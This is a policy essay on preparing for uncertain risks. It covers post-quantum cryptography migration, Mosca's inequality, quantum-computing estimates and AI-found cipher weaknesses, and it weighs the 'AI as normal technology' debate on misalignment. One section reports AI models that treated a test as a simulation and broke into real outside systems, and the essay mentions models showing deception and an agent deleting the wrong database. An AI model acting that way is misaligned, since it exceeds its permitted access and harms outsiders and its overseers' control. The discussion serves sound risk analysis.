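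An eavesdropper who can't decrypt a message today can store it and try again later. American codebreakers did this with Soviet telegrams from the 1940s and were still working on them in 1980. In the June 2026 executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, President Trump gave this risk as a reason to act now.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the problem to three numbers. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the years until a machine can break it. If

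x + y > z,

it is already too late to protect some of the data.

Suppose a hospital must keep each record private for 30 years and needs 10 years to replace its encryption. It sends its last record under the old encryption in year 10, and that record has to stay secret until year 40. If a capable quantum computer arrives in year 35, anyone who stored the traffic can read the records sent between years 5 and 10 while they are still sensitive.

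The table gives the same calculation for other kinds of data. Each figure is the number of years of traffic, out of the 10 before the switch, that an eavesdropper could read in time.

| Data must stay secret for | Machine in 5 years | In 15 years | In 25 years | In 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (a sealed bid) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 years (a trade secret) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 years (a medical record) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

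Nobody knows z, but the inequality can also be applied to a range of possible dates. The adviser at the start of this report gave a technology a 20 percent chance of arriving within 10 years, 50 percent within 25 and 80 percent within 50. If those odds applied to quantum computers, and the probability rose in a straight line between those dates, the chance that some data is exposed would be about 22 percent for the bids, 40 percent for the trade secrets and 68 percent for the medical records. On the same forecast, the hospital therefore has far more reason to hurry than the other two organisations.

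Mosca's x, the secrecy period, also makes it harder to wait for a warning. For everything to stay protected, the warning time has to cover the delay, the migration and the secrecy period, so the earlier inequality becomes W ≥ D + L + x. The hospital would need more than 40 years' notice, and a sign that early is unlikely to be clear.

Signatures are less urgent to replace than encryption. A future quantum computer can't make a phone install a false update today, so x is close to zero. The exception is equipment that can check only one kind of signature, such as some satellites, because it stays exposed until its owner replaces it.

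In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015), Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that a quantum computer could break RSA-2048 by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. As he thought likely, 2026 has come without a quantum computer that can do this.

### Testing the replacements

A 2006 workshop in Leuven, Belgium, brought together researchers who wanted encryption that would withstand Shor's algorithm. Ten years later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, began a public competition. It accepted 69 candidates. The timeline in NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017) lists six conferences between 2018 and 2025 at which researchers could compare attacks and defences.

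Nobody can prove outright that a quantum-resistant cryptographic system is secure, so people come to trust one because able mathematicians have tried for years to break it and failed. In February 2022 a researcher broke Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round of NIST's selection process. That July NIST kept SIKE, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, for further study, and within weeks two researchers broke it too. Both attacks ran on ordinary computers. Rainbow dated from 2005 and the idea behind SIKE from 2011, so their weaknesses had gone unnoticed for 17 and 11 years. A government rushing to adopt a standard in 2021 could have chosen either.

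Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, had tried SIKE with real users in 2019. They paired it with a conventional method, so an attacker would have had to break both. Pairing is a sensible way to adopt a new system early, because a flaw in the new method leaves users no worse off than before.

NIST issued its first three standards in August 2024, eight years after the process began, according to *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* by NCCoE, the NIST centre that helps organisations switch. If NIST had waited until 2026 to begin, the standards would have been ready in 2034 at the same pace, three years after the current deadline for agencies to replace their old systems with ones that use the standards. An emergency effort would probably have gone faster, but it would have left less time to find weaknesses like those in SIKE and Rainbow.

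Encryption seems to need a longer head start than the couple of years that Ord thought serial depth could justify, but AI may be changing that. In July 2026, researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The model did the work in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. NIST was still evaluating HAWK, and no production system relied on it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought this was about the best time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world is still choosing its new cryptographic systems.

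### Deadlines, costs and adoption

A 2022 American memorandum set 2035 as the target for the whole federal government, and the June 2026 order brought the main deadlines forward by four to five years, according to The Hacker News (2026). By the end of 2030, agencies must change how their most valuable and sensitive systems agree on keys, and by the end of 2031 they must change how those systems sign data. Separate rules require new purchases for national security systems to resist quantum attack from 1 January 2027. Britain has asked organisations to finish their most important changes by 2031 and the rest by 2035.

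NIST also decides when to withdraw approval from the old methods. Its 2024 draft would have disallowed RSA and elliptic curves after 2035. The final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), is meant to help agencies carry out the faster order.

In July 2024 the White House estimated that the federal migration would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems. The estimate came before the deadlines were moved up, and faster work may cost more. The research and the competition must have cost far less than replacing the equipment will, which made them easier to justify even to someone who thought a quantum computer able to break encryption was unlikely.

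The new methods have spread quickly where a few companies control both ends of the connection. By October 2025 more than half of the human web traffic through Cloudflare used post-quantum key agreement, mostly because browser makers had switched it on. Hardly any websites had switched to post-quantum signatures. Progress inside organisations is slower. In June 2026 Trump was still telling agencies to name an official to lead the work within 30 days. He also ordered guidance on how to list the encryption inside a product, because organisations need to find their old encryption before they can replace it.

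### The size of the machine

Physical qubits are error-prone, so engineers plan to combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography would require at most a few thousand logical qubits, but that error correction means this would take between hundreds of thousands and millions of physical qubits.

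Estimates of the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 have fallen quickly. In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå calculated that 20 million physical qubits would be enough. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut that estimate by a factor of more than 20. It kept the same assumptions about the hardware, so the reduction came entirely from better methods. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) has since shortened the estimated running time on a machine of about the reduced size.

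Elliptic curves look even easier to break. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google and elsewhere, gives a much lower estimate for them. Other teams have reached smaller numbers by assuming different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives 67,000 to 102,000 qubits for RSA-2048 in two of its designs, well above the number in its title. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest recent figure for RSA, assuming a kind of qubit that suppresses one of the two main types of error.

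| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | minutes |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | about 23,000 | 3.1 days |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | RSA-2048 | 1 million | 2.7 days |

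The cat-qubit figure deserves less weight than Gidney's. Most of the researchers who produced it work for Alice & Bob, which makes cat qubits. They assume that each qubit can go about 100 years without the type of error that cat qubits suppress, far longer than anyone has measured. If a qubit can go only about an hour without that error, they estimate that the machine needs roughly 45,000 cat qubits.

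Someone who tracked only the size of quantum computers would have missed most of this progress. Published estimates may also stop being a reliable warning, because the next team may not announce anything. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits and instead released a mathematical proof that the circuits perform as described. This secrecy didn't gain much time, since an independent team published a comparable design three months later.

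### The sceptics' case

Sceptics point out that existing quantum computers are far too small to break encryption. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) reports that the largest have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and that no demonstration has used more than about a hundred logical qubits. Gidney's machine would need roughly 1,000 times as many physical qubits as the largest machines have. A cautious estimate from 2022 was that breaking an elliptic-curve key within an hour would take 317 million physical qubits.

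Demonstrations of quantum factoring have also been weak. In 2025 Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, and Stephan Neuhaus matched the published records with a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog, to show that researchers had picked numbers that were easy to factor. Gutmann argues that attackers nearly always get around encryption instead of breaking it, so the money spent on replacing it would do more good elsewhere. According to IBM figures that Paoletto cites in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, most data breaches come from human error. This is the near-term argument again, and it is strong for an organisation that still loses data to stolen passwords.

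Gutmann and Neuhaus are right about the factoring records, but those records are a poor warning sign. Breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of operations in a row without an uncorrected error, and a machine that can't correct its errors can complete only thousands. The largest number honestly factored by a quantum computer could therefore stay tiny until error correction works at scale, then grow very quickly. Hanson would call that lumpy progress. Pappalardo and colleagues suggest an easier problem as a first milestone. Ordinary computers can already solve it, but a quantum computer would need about 6,700 cat qubits to do so, instead of 23,000. Officials could watch for that milestone, though they might have little time left once a quantum computer reached it.

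The sceptics' doubts matter most for data that only needs to stay secret for a short time. If the machine is 35 years away, a company that must protect its data for ten years and needs ten years to migrate can wait 15 years before starting. The hospital can't wait, even if the sceptics' dates are right. This fits the advice of Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He wants organisations with sensitive data or complicated systems to speed up and most others to take a measured approach, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

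### The year 2000 problem

People can prepare late even when they know the date. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Robert Bemer, who had helped design a standard code for text, warned about the problem in print in 1971.

Most organisations did little about the year 2000 computer problem until the second half of the 1990s. In early 1997 American federal agencies expected their repairs to cost $2.3 billion, but they eventually spent about $8.5 billion. The research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. Few important systems failed on 1 January 2000. Some people conclude that the repairs worked, and others that much of the money was wasted, since Italy and other countries that spent far less also had few failures.

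Organisations had almost 30 years' warning of the year-2000 computer bug and delayed for most of that time, but the fixed date made them finish. Nobody knows when quantum computers will be able to break current encryption, so the American government has set its own deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for replacing it. These deadlines are a weaker incentive, because the harm from missing them could go unnoticed. A payroll system that failed in January 2000 would have brought angry calls the same week, but a spy agency that learned to read old messages would keep it secret.

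Cryptographers, by contrast, had replacements ready years before the new deadlines, although they never had a date to work towards. This was possible because a fairly small group of researchers could make progress without persuading every company to spend money. Getting thousands of organisations to change their systems is slower, as it was with the year 2000 bug.

### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

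On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. They reported no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted everyone to adopt the new standards faster. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported them the same day. One researcher told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was quite rare.

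The agencies didn't name the affected systems. Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to research Anthropic had released days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind two of NIST's three standards. That research produced no practical break, but it left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the long-term security of those two standards. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

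Anthropic and OpenAI cleared up the confusion in a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they are unrelated to the work on lattices and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are keeping their methods secret and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

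By their account, preparing for quantum computers helps here. The new standards use different mathematics without these weaknesses, so the same migration deals with both threats. Nobody planned it for this purpose, although Mosca had defined z broadly enough to include any other advance that breaks the old systems. The benefit doesn't depend on when, or whether, a quantum computer arrives, which considerably weakens the sceptics' case. If the companies had found the same weaknesses in 2015, there would have been no tested standard to switch to.

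The NSA also stressed "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding the system around it. According to Otto's description of the guidance, the NSA considers this as important as the strength of the algorithm. Few organisations seem to have much crypto-agility yet. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their migrations several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Their haste suggests the preparation was useful but incomplete. Companies with older equipment will find it harder to speed up, and the NSA has told operators of national security systems to identify which machines they cannot update.

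Rushing the change also has drawbacks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that panic is an expensive way to do a major upgrade, and that the government made the panic worse by withholding details. The experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly. Even a faster migration cannot protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

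Agility also helps little without a good alternative to switch to. The main standards for agreeing on keys and for signing both use lattices, and the backup for agreeing on keys is unfinished, as Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out. NIST chose that backup, HQC, in March 2025 and expected standardizing it to take about two years. Signatures already have an alternative, because the third of the 2024 standards doesn't use lattices.

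## The case against preparing for speculative AI risks, and the replies

People preparing for advanced AI have nothing as precise as Shor's algorithm to guide them. Partly for this reason, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that governments should not build policy around superintelligence. They use "normal" to include transformative technologies such as electricity, to which they compare AI. They expect AI to change most work, but over decades and with people still in control of it.

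### Why they expect AI to spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improving an AI model, building a useful product with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step is usually the slowest. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and retrain their workers.

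Safety concerns slow adoption further. The two had earlier examined about 50 systems that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores. Most used decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which comes too late to be useful for early warning. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

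If this pattern holds, people will see most of AI's effects coming and have time to respond, as the near-term argument requires. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, objected later in 2025 that the keenest users, not the most cautious hospital, determine how fast AI spreads. It cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) with an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up one percentage point from the year before. These surveys can't settle the matter, because doctors can try a tool without relying on it.

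The AI Futures Project has a better argument about the AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as it works. If the danger comes from AI that helps to build more powerful AI, hospitals' caution won't delay it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge a similar limit to their argument in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect job losses to be gradual, but not to expect years of warning before an attack.

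### What makes a risk speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero, but further research could settle the question. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and they found out which by taking more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a 10 percent estimate for nuclear war is different because it reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation is unlikely to resolve it.

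In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk. This is the risk that an advanced AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user and causes a disaster. In the standard thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would give such a system that much power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible ignored the traffic laws, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. They acknowledge that leading models had already shown some deception by 2025, but consider this an engineering problem.

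They also reject the usual way of deciding how much to spend on such a risk, which is to multiply its probability by the harm it would do. They consider the probability of AI catastrophe deeply uncertain, and forecasters who estimate it anyway often differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

Another objection is about legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection applies to measures such as licensing AI developers, and it would stand even if everyone agreed on when AGI would arrive.

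### What they would prepare for

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the ability to limit harm from any source and recover from it. They would strengthen the points an attacker has to get through, such as email filters, hospital networks and the companies that make synthetic DNA, instead of relying on the AI model to refuse dangerous requests. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud.

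| Their advice in 2025 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Do now, whatever AI turns out to be | Protect the free press and fair labour markets; fund research on AI risks; hire technical experts into government; require transparency and incident reports; protect whistleblowers; build early warning systems and defences against known risks |
| Do cautiously, and be ready to change course | Encourage competition and open release of models; make AI widely available to defenders; spread oversight among several regulators |
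| Reject | Licences to build or distribute powerful AI; bans on models whose weights anyone can download; export controls meant to keep powerful AI from other countries |

They call the rejected measures "nonproliferation" and argue that these would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if a model leaked. They concede that the measures in the middle row could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

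They would not try to plan for whatever follows the advanced but controllable AI they describe. They say someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial economy but could not have predicted computers. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that this argument does not apply to laws on current problems such as deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

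### Whether speculative risks can wait

The AI Futures Project objects to the category of speculative risk. It argues that nuclear war is speculative in the same way, because forecasters also disagree about how likely it is. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. Unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could also settle much of the question. The Project adds that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves worry that AI will erode social trust, a risk for which nobody has a precise model.

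The last point is a good one. If the lack of a reliable probability disqualifies a risk, it also disqualifies several that they want governments to address. They could answer that measures against those risks restrict fewer freedoms, but that argument is about the drawbacks of the measures and does not require a special category of risk.

Second, the AI Futures Project argues that even a sound category would be a bad guide to action. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups with different views of COVID-19. One extrapolated its rapid growth and expected a pandemic. The other thought very bad outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes that fast, though its members couldn't always explain why that would hold for COVID-19. Waiting for certainty would have meant acting too late. The blogger Scott Alexander and his co-authors on the reply object to treating a very uncertain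 danger as if it certainly won't happen.

That is somewhat unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who never tell governments to ignore misalignment. The AI Futures Project admits that it inferred this advice. The asteroid was also a speculative risk by their definition, and astronomers sensibly measured its path while the possible impact was still seven years away. Gathering evidence first is a good plan when the answer will come before preparation has to begin, but nobody knows whether it will in the case of misalignment.

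The other disputed thesis is that risks need no preparation until they are immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor give no dates, but the AI Futures Project guesses from their comparison with the Industrial Revolution that they expect the next stage in 50 to 100 years. It argues that some basic steps would be worthwhile even on that timeline, because people often regret that an earlier generation didn't start sooner on problems such as climate change, the American national debt, antibiotic resistance and expensive housing.

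These four examples are weak evidence about machines nobody has built, because in each case the harm was already building up while people neglected it, and its causes were fairly well understood. The climate example even includes a warning against too much caution, since the authors regret that earlier generations sabotaged nuclear power. But they accept that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, and claim only that preparing for them still has some value.

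### The incidents of 2026

Some of what Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers would catch early has now happened outside the laboratory. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

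This resembles the robot that ignores traffic laws on its way to the shop. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that testing found the problem, as they predicted. But they also argued that AI's risks arise mainly during deployment rather than development. Here the tests themselves affected outsiders, which shows that testing protects people only if the model can't get out of the test.

The catastrophe that critics called speculative has not happened. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and no model is known to have hidden its aims until it had enough power to act on them. The incidents make it harder to believe that companies will always contain a reckless system, but they don't show that such a system would seek control of anything. A forecaster who thought misalignment was an ordinary engineering problem would also have expected some accidents like these.

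Predictions about AI's effects on society have also been poor, which supports the first premise of the near-term argument. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened, while the mental health effects of chatbots had surprised most observers. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, made very accurate predictions about the technology of the following five years, but by his own admission his predictions about its social effects were much less accurate.

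### How their position has changed

Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer the AI Futures Project point by point, because they thought it had mostly not addressed their argument. They also warned that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong rather than slightly wrong, so a government has reason to hedge even if it finds them persuasive.

In a footnote to the same guide, they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself. Narayanan gave this exception more prominence in his July 2026 conference keynote, saying the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. He still doubted that self-improvement would lead directly to superintelligence, because some obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A new medicine, for example, can need 10 to 15 years of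 clinical trials.

He also reported that over about 24 months, leading agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had become dramatically more accurate, while their reliability had improved by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Businesses have good reason to be slow to adopt an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong database, but the same unreliability makes accidents more likely at businesses that adopt it anyway.

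The two have become somewhat more tolerant of restrictions as well. In 2025 they listed export controls among the nonproliferation measures policymakers should reject. In their 2026 follow-up, they call American controls on chips a "modest intervention" about which reasonable people can disagree, and they accept that government tests before a model's release could give defenders more time.

Kapoor and Narayanan were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view on jobs but not on safety. Thompson argues that if AI could improve itself, it might quickly develop abilities that would strain economies, laws and governments. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that rivals, including some that publish their models' weights, are at most months behind the best systems, so restrictions would delay such abilities by only months. A longer delay, they argue, would require ever wider government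 control over research, with no obvious place to stop.

Narayanan and Kapoor haven't accepted their critics' forecast, but in November 2026 they announced a nonprofit research organisation that will study, among other things, the prospects for recursive self-improvement, a possibility they once thought barely worth discussing. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes alignment as one part of a broad portfolio of defences and resilience as the most neglected part. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had said that controlling AI without aligning it didn't seem particularly hard.

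### Whether distant risks crowd out present harms

Another complaint is that talk of future AI takes attention and money from people AI is harming today. Müller and Spielkamp make this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the effects of automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously but object to the outsized attention AGI receives when current models already need governing.

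Critics object partly to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. They are right that multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by countless future generations can make it outweigh everything else, including present injustices, but the case for preparing doesn't need that calculation. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone now alive is already about 80 million expected deaths. The critics' other objection still applies to that figure, because the 1 percent is somebody's opinion and not a measured frequency.

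As evidence of diverted money, Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, along with grants from OpenAI and a British-led alignment fund. This funding shows that the field has rich supporters, but not that those supporters would otherwise have paid for work on discrimination or surveillance.

The AI Futures Project replies that catastrophic misalignment gets less attention than concerns such as bias and fairness. By its count, papers on those concerns outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment at major AI conferences by at least ten to one. Microsoft reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, while the AI Futures Project estimates that all companies together have about 125 alignment researchers. The second figure is very rough, because it is a quarter of a 2022 projection for the whole world. Neither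 side's numbers measure crowding out, that is, whether one field shrank because the other grew.

The claim that speculative AI risks draw attention away from immediate harms is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is decent evidence against the claim as it applies to the public. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time for hearings and can pass only so many bills.

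News coverage may also differ from opinion. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the AI debate that September, after a security incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Sinha says this happens at least once a year. If these episodes do push other subjects out of the news, they may do so only briefly.

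The philosopher Seth Lazar considers the claim in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argues that attention is not a fixed quantity, and that whether one cause helps or hurts another is an empirical question. He notes that critics made the same complaint about the ethics of nanotechnology twenty years ago. When officials funded safety work on nanotechnology, they favored particles already on sale over the distant risk.

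### How far ahead it is worth looking

Lazar defends what he calls anticipatory ethics, the practice of identifying a technology's moral problems early enough to change its design. He accepts that people who do this work can lend credibility to marketing, dwell on the worst outcomes, and forget that laws and customs shape what a machine does, and that their predictions are often wrong.

Lazar proposes that researchers ask what hazards would follow if AI gained a particular ability while society stayed roughly as it is, instead of predicting what will happen overall. For example, if agents could do most computer tasks and a few large platforms controlled them, those platforms would probably gain power. Someone can prepare for that hazard without believing it is inevitable. Lazar limits the method to a "technological horizon", the futures that people can reasonably understand from today's systems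 and institutions.

He cites discriminatory algorithms as a case where early warnings succeeded. Researchers warned early that careless machine learning would disadvantage minorities, and the harm has been smaller than their work might have suggested. The warnings probably helped, but Narayanan and Kapoor's survey suggests another explanation, which is that organisations hardly used modern machine learning to make consequential decisions about people.

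Lazar thinks looking past the horizon is generally a bad strategy. But he suspects that transformative AI lies within it, because there is a real chance that today's leading companies will build it within a decade from systems similar to current ones. If it takes 50 years, his test would count against doing most detailed work on it now.

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects superintelligence to matter enormously but advises against writing detailed policy for it. He says the specific proposals so far have "turned out mostly inapplicable", but names none. The seabed nickel quotas show that this can happen, but without examples it is hard to judge how often it has happened in AI.

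Leicht would rather protect governments' ability to make good decisions about superintelligence later. Human-level AI could put many office workers out of work, leave some countries without access to the best systems, and change the world faster than officials can follow. A government dealing with these problems might make terrible choices about superintelligence. So he recommends working now on jobs, fair access to AI and technical knowledge within government. Müller and Spielkamp start from very different values but reach a similar conclusion. They suggest that human rights abuses could weaken democracy until countries could no longer cooperate against an existential threat.

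His plan assumes that at least a few years will pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, and he says it won't suit anyone who expects a rapid intelligence explosion. If the gap is only a year, a government that waits for human-level AI before drafting its rules has to debate, pass and enforce them within that year.

### How long resilience takes

Much of resilience is slow to build, so relying on it does not entirely avoid guessing about the future. Kapoor and Narayanan say it needs new laws, money, early warning systems and cooperation between many agencies, and that American governments are bad at all this. When they wrote in 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

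Suppose a company finds that its newest model can break into hospital networks. Rivals will publish a similar model in six months, and restrictions delay that by another six. If hospitals need four years to replace their vulnerable equipment, they will be exposed for three years. To be ready in time, they would have had to start three years before anyone saw the model do it, when the risk was still speculative.

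These figures are invented, but encryption is a real example of the problem. Replacing it is the kind of defence that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. The work will have taken 25 years from the first workshop to the main American deadline. Keeping the weaknesses that AI found in 2026 secret gained useful time because the replacement was already well advanced.

A resilience programme is therefore a form of early preparation, and the two sides agree on more of it than their dispute suggests. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". Both sides want transparency rules, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and international cooperation, all of which a minister could begin without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

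Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project still disagree about how much to spend on misalignment and whether to restrict what companies build. Their positions on open models are closer than they sound, since the AI Futures Project doesn't want to ban them and expects companies' own systems to become dangerous first. But Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to release models openly while staying ready to change course has a practical flaw, because a government can't undo a release the way it can repeal a subsidy once thousands of people have downloaded the model.

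## AI measures meant to be useful whenever the technology arrives

Transparency rules and incident reports appeal to people who disagree about superintelligence or about when advanced AI will arrive. Several groups have tried to build a whole AI policy out of such measures, which a minister could adopt without choosing a forecast. It is harder than it looks to distinguish robust measures, which are worth adopting across most plausible arrival dates, from timeline-dependent ones, which are worth adopting only if the technology arrives within a certain period.

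### The method flood planners use

These proposals draw on decision making under deep uncertainty, a method that planners developed in the early to mid-2000s. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with "predict-then-act", in which officials rank dangers by likelihood and harm and prepare for those that rank highest, as Britain does with its risk register. Under the newer method, officials choose a plan that does tolerably well across many futures, agree on signs to watch for, and change course when they appear. American defence planners, bank supervisors and Dutch flood planners have used versions of it.

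Suppose a Dutch town has a dyke that will hold until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. (The figures are invented.) A storm barrier would protect the town after that, but it takes 20 years to build, and nobody knows whether the sea will rise by 0.5 or 1.5 centimetres a year. The council doesn't have to settle the question. At the faster rate the sea would rise 30 centimetres during construction, so the council should start building when the rise reaches 20 centimetres. That will happen in about 13 years if the sea rises quickly and in 40 if it rises slowly. In general,

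starting level = level at which the defence fails − (fastest plausible rate × lead time).

Meanwhile, the council can ban new houses where the barrier would go. This measure is robust because it costs little and leaves room to build the barrier at any date. Building the barrier today would be timeline-dependent.

The council needs a quantity it can measure, a known level at which the dyke fails, and a limit on how fast the sea can rise. People planning for AI have only poor equivalents of all three.

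### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy AI regulation for now while spending heavily on the ability to regulate well later. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They make four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI could really arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good and harm it will bring, or how best to govern it.
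3. A technology this powerful, with military uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait for the technology to exist.

They don't defend the first assumption, and in a shorter version of the argument Bullock (2026) asks readers to grant only some possibility that the technology will arrive within about 15 years. The argument depends most on the fourth assumption, because without long lead times a government could wait.

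They are cautious about detailed rules because of cases like the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They want AI companies to publish their safety policies and send the more sensitive details to a federal agency. They also want the law to protect employees who tell the government about a serious danger, even when nobody has broken a law. California's current protection for such disclosures covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. Under their proposals, governments would also test models, set security standards that companies must meet to win federal contracts, and hire more experts than they need today. American states could keep passing AI laws until Congress decided what should replace them.

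They also want regulators, not legislators, to define which models a law covers. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. A regulator could have changed the threshold fairly quickly, while legislators would have had to pass another bill.

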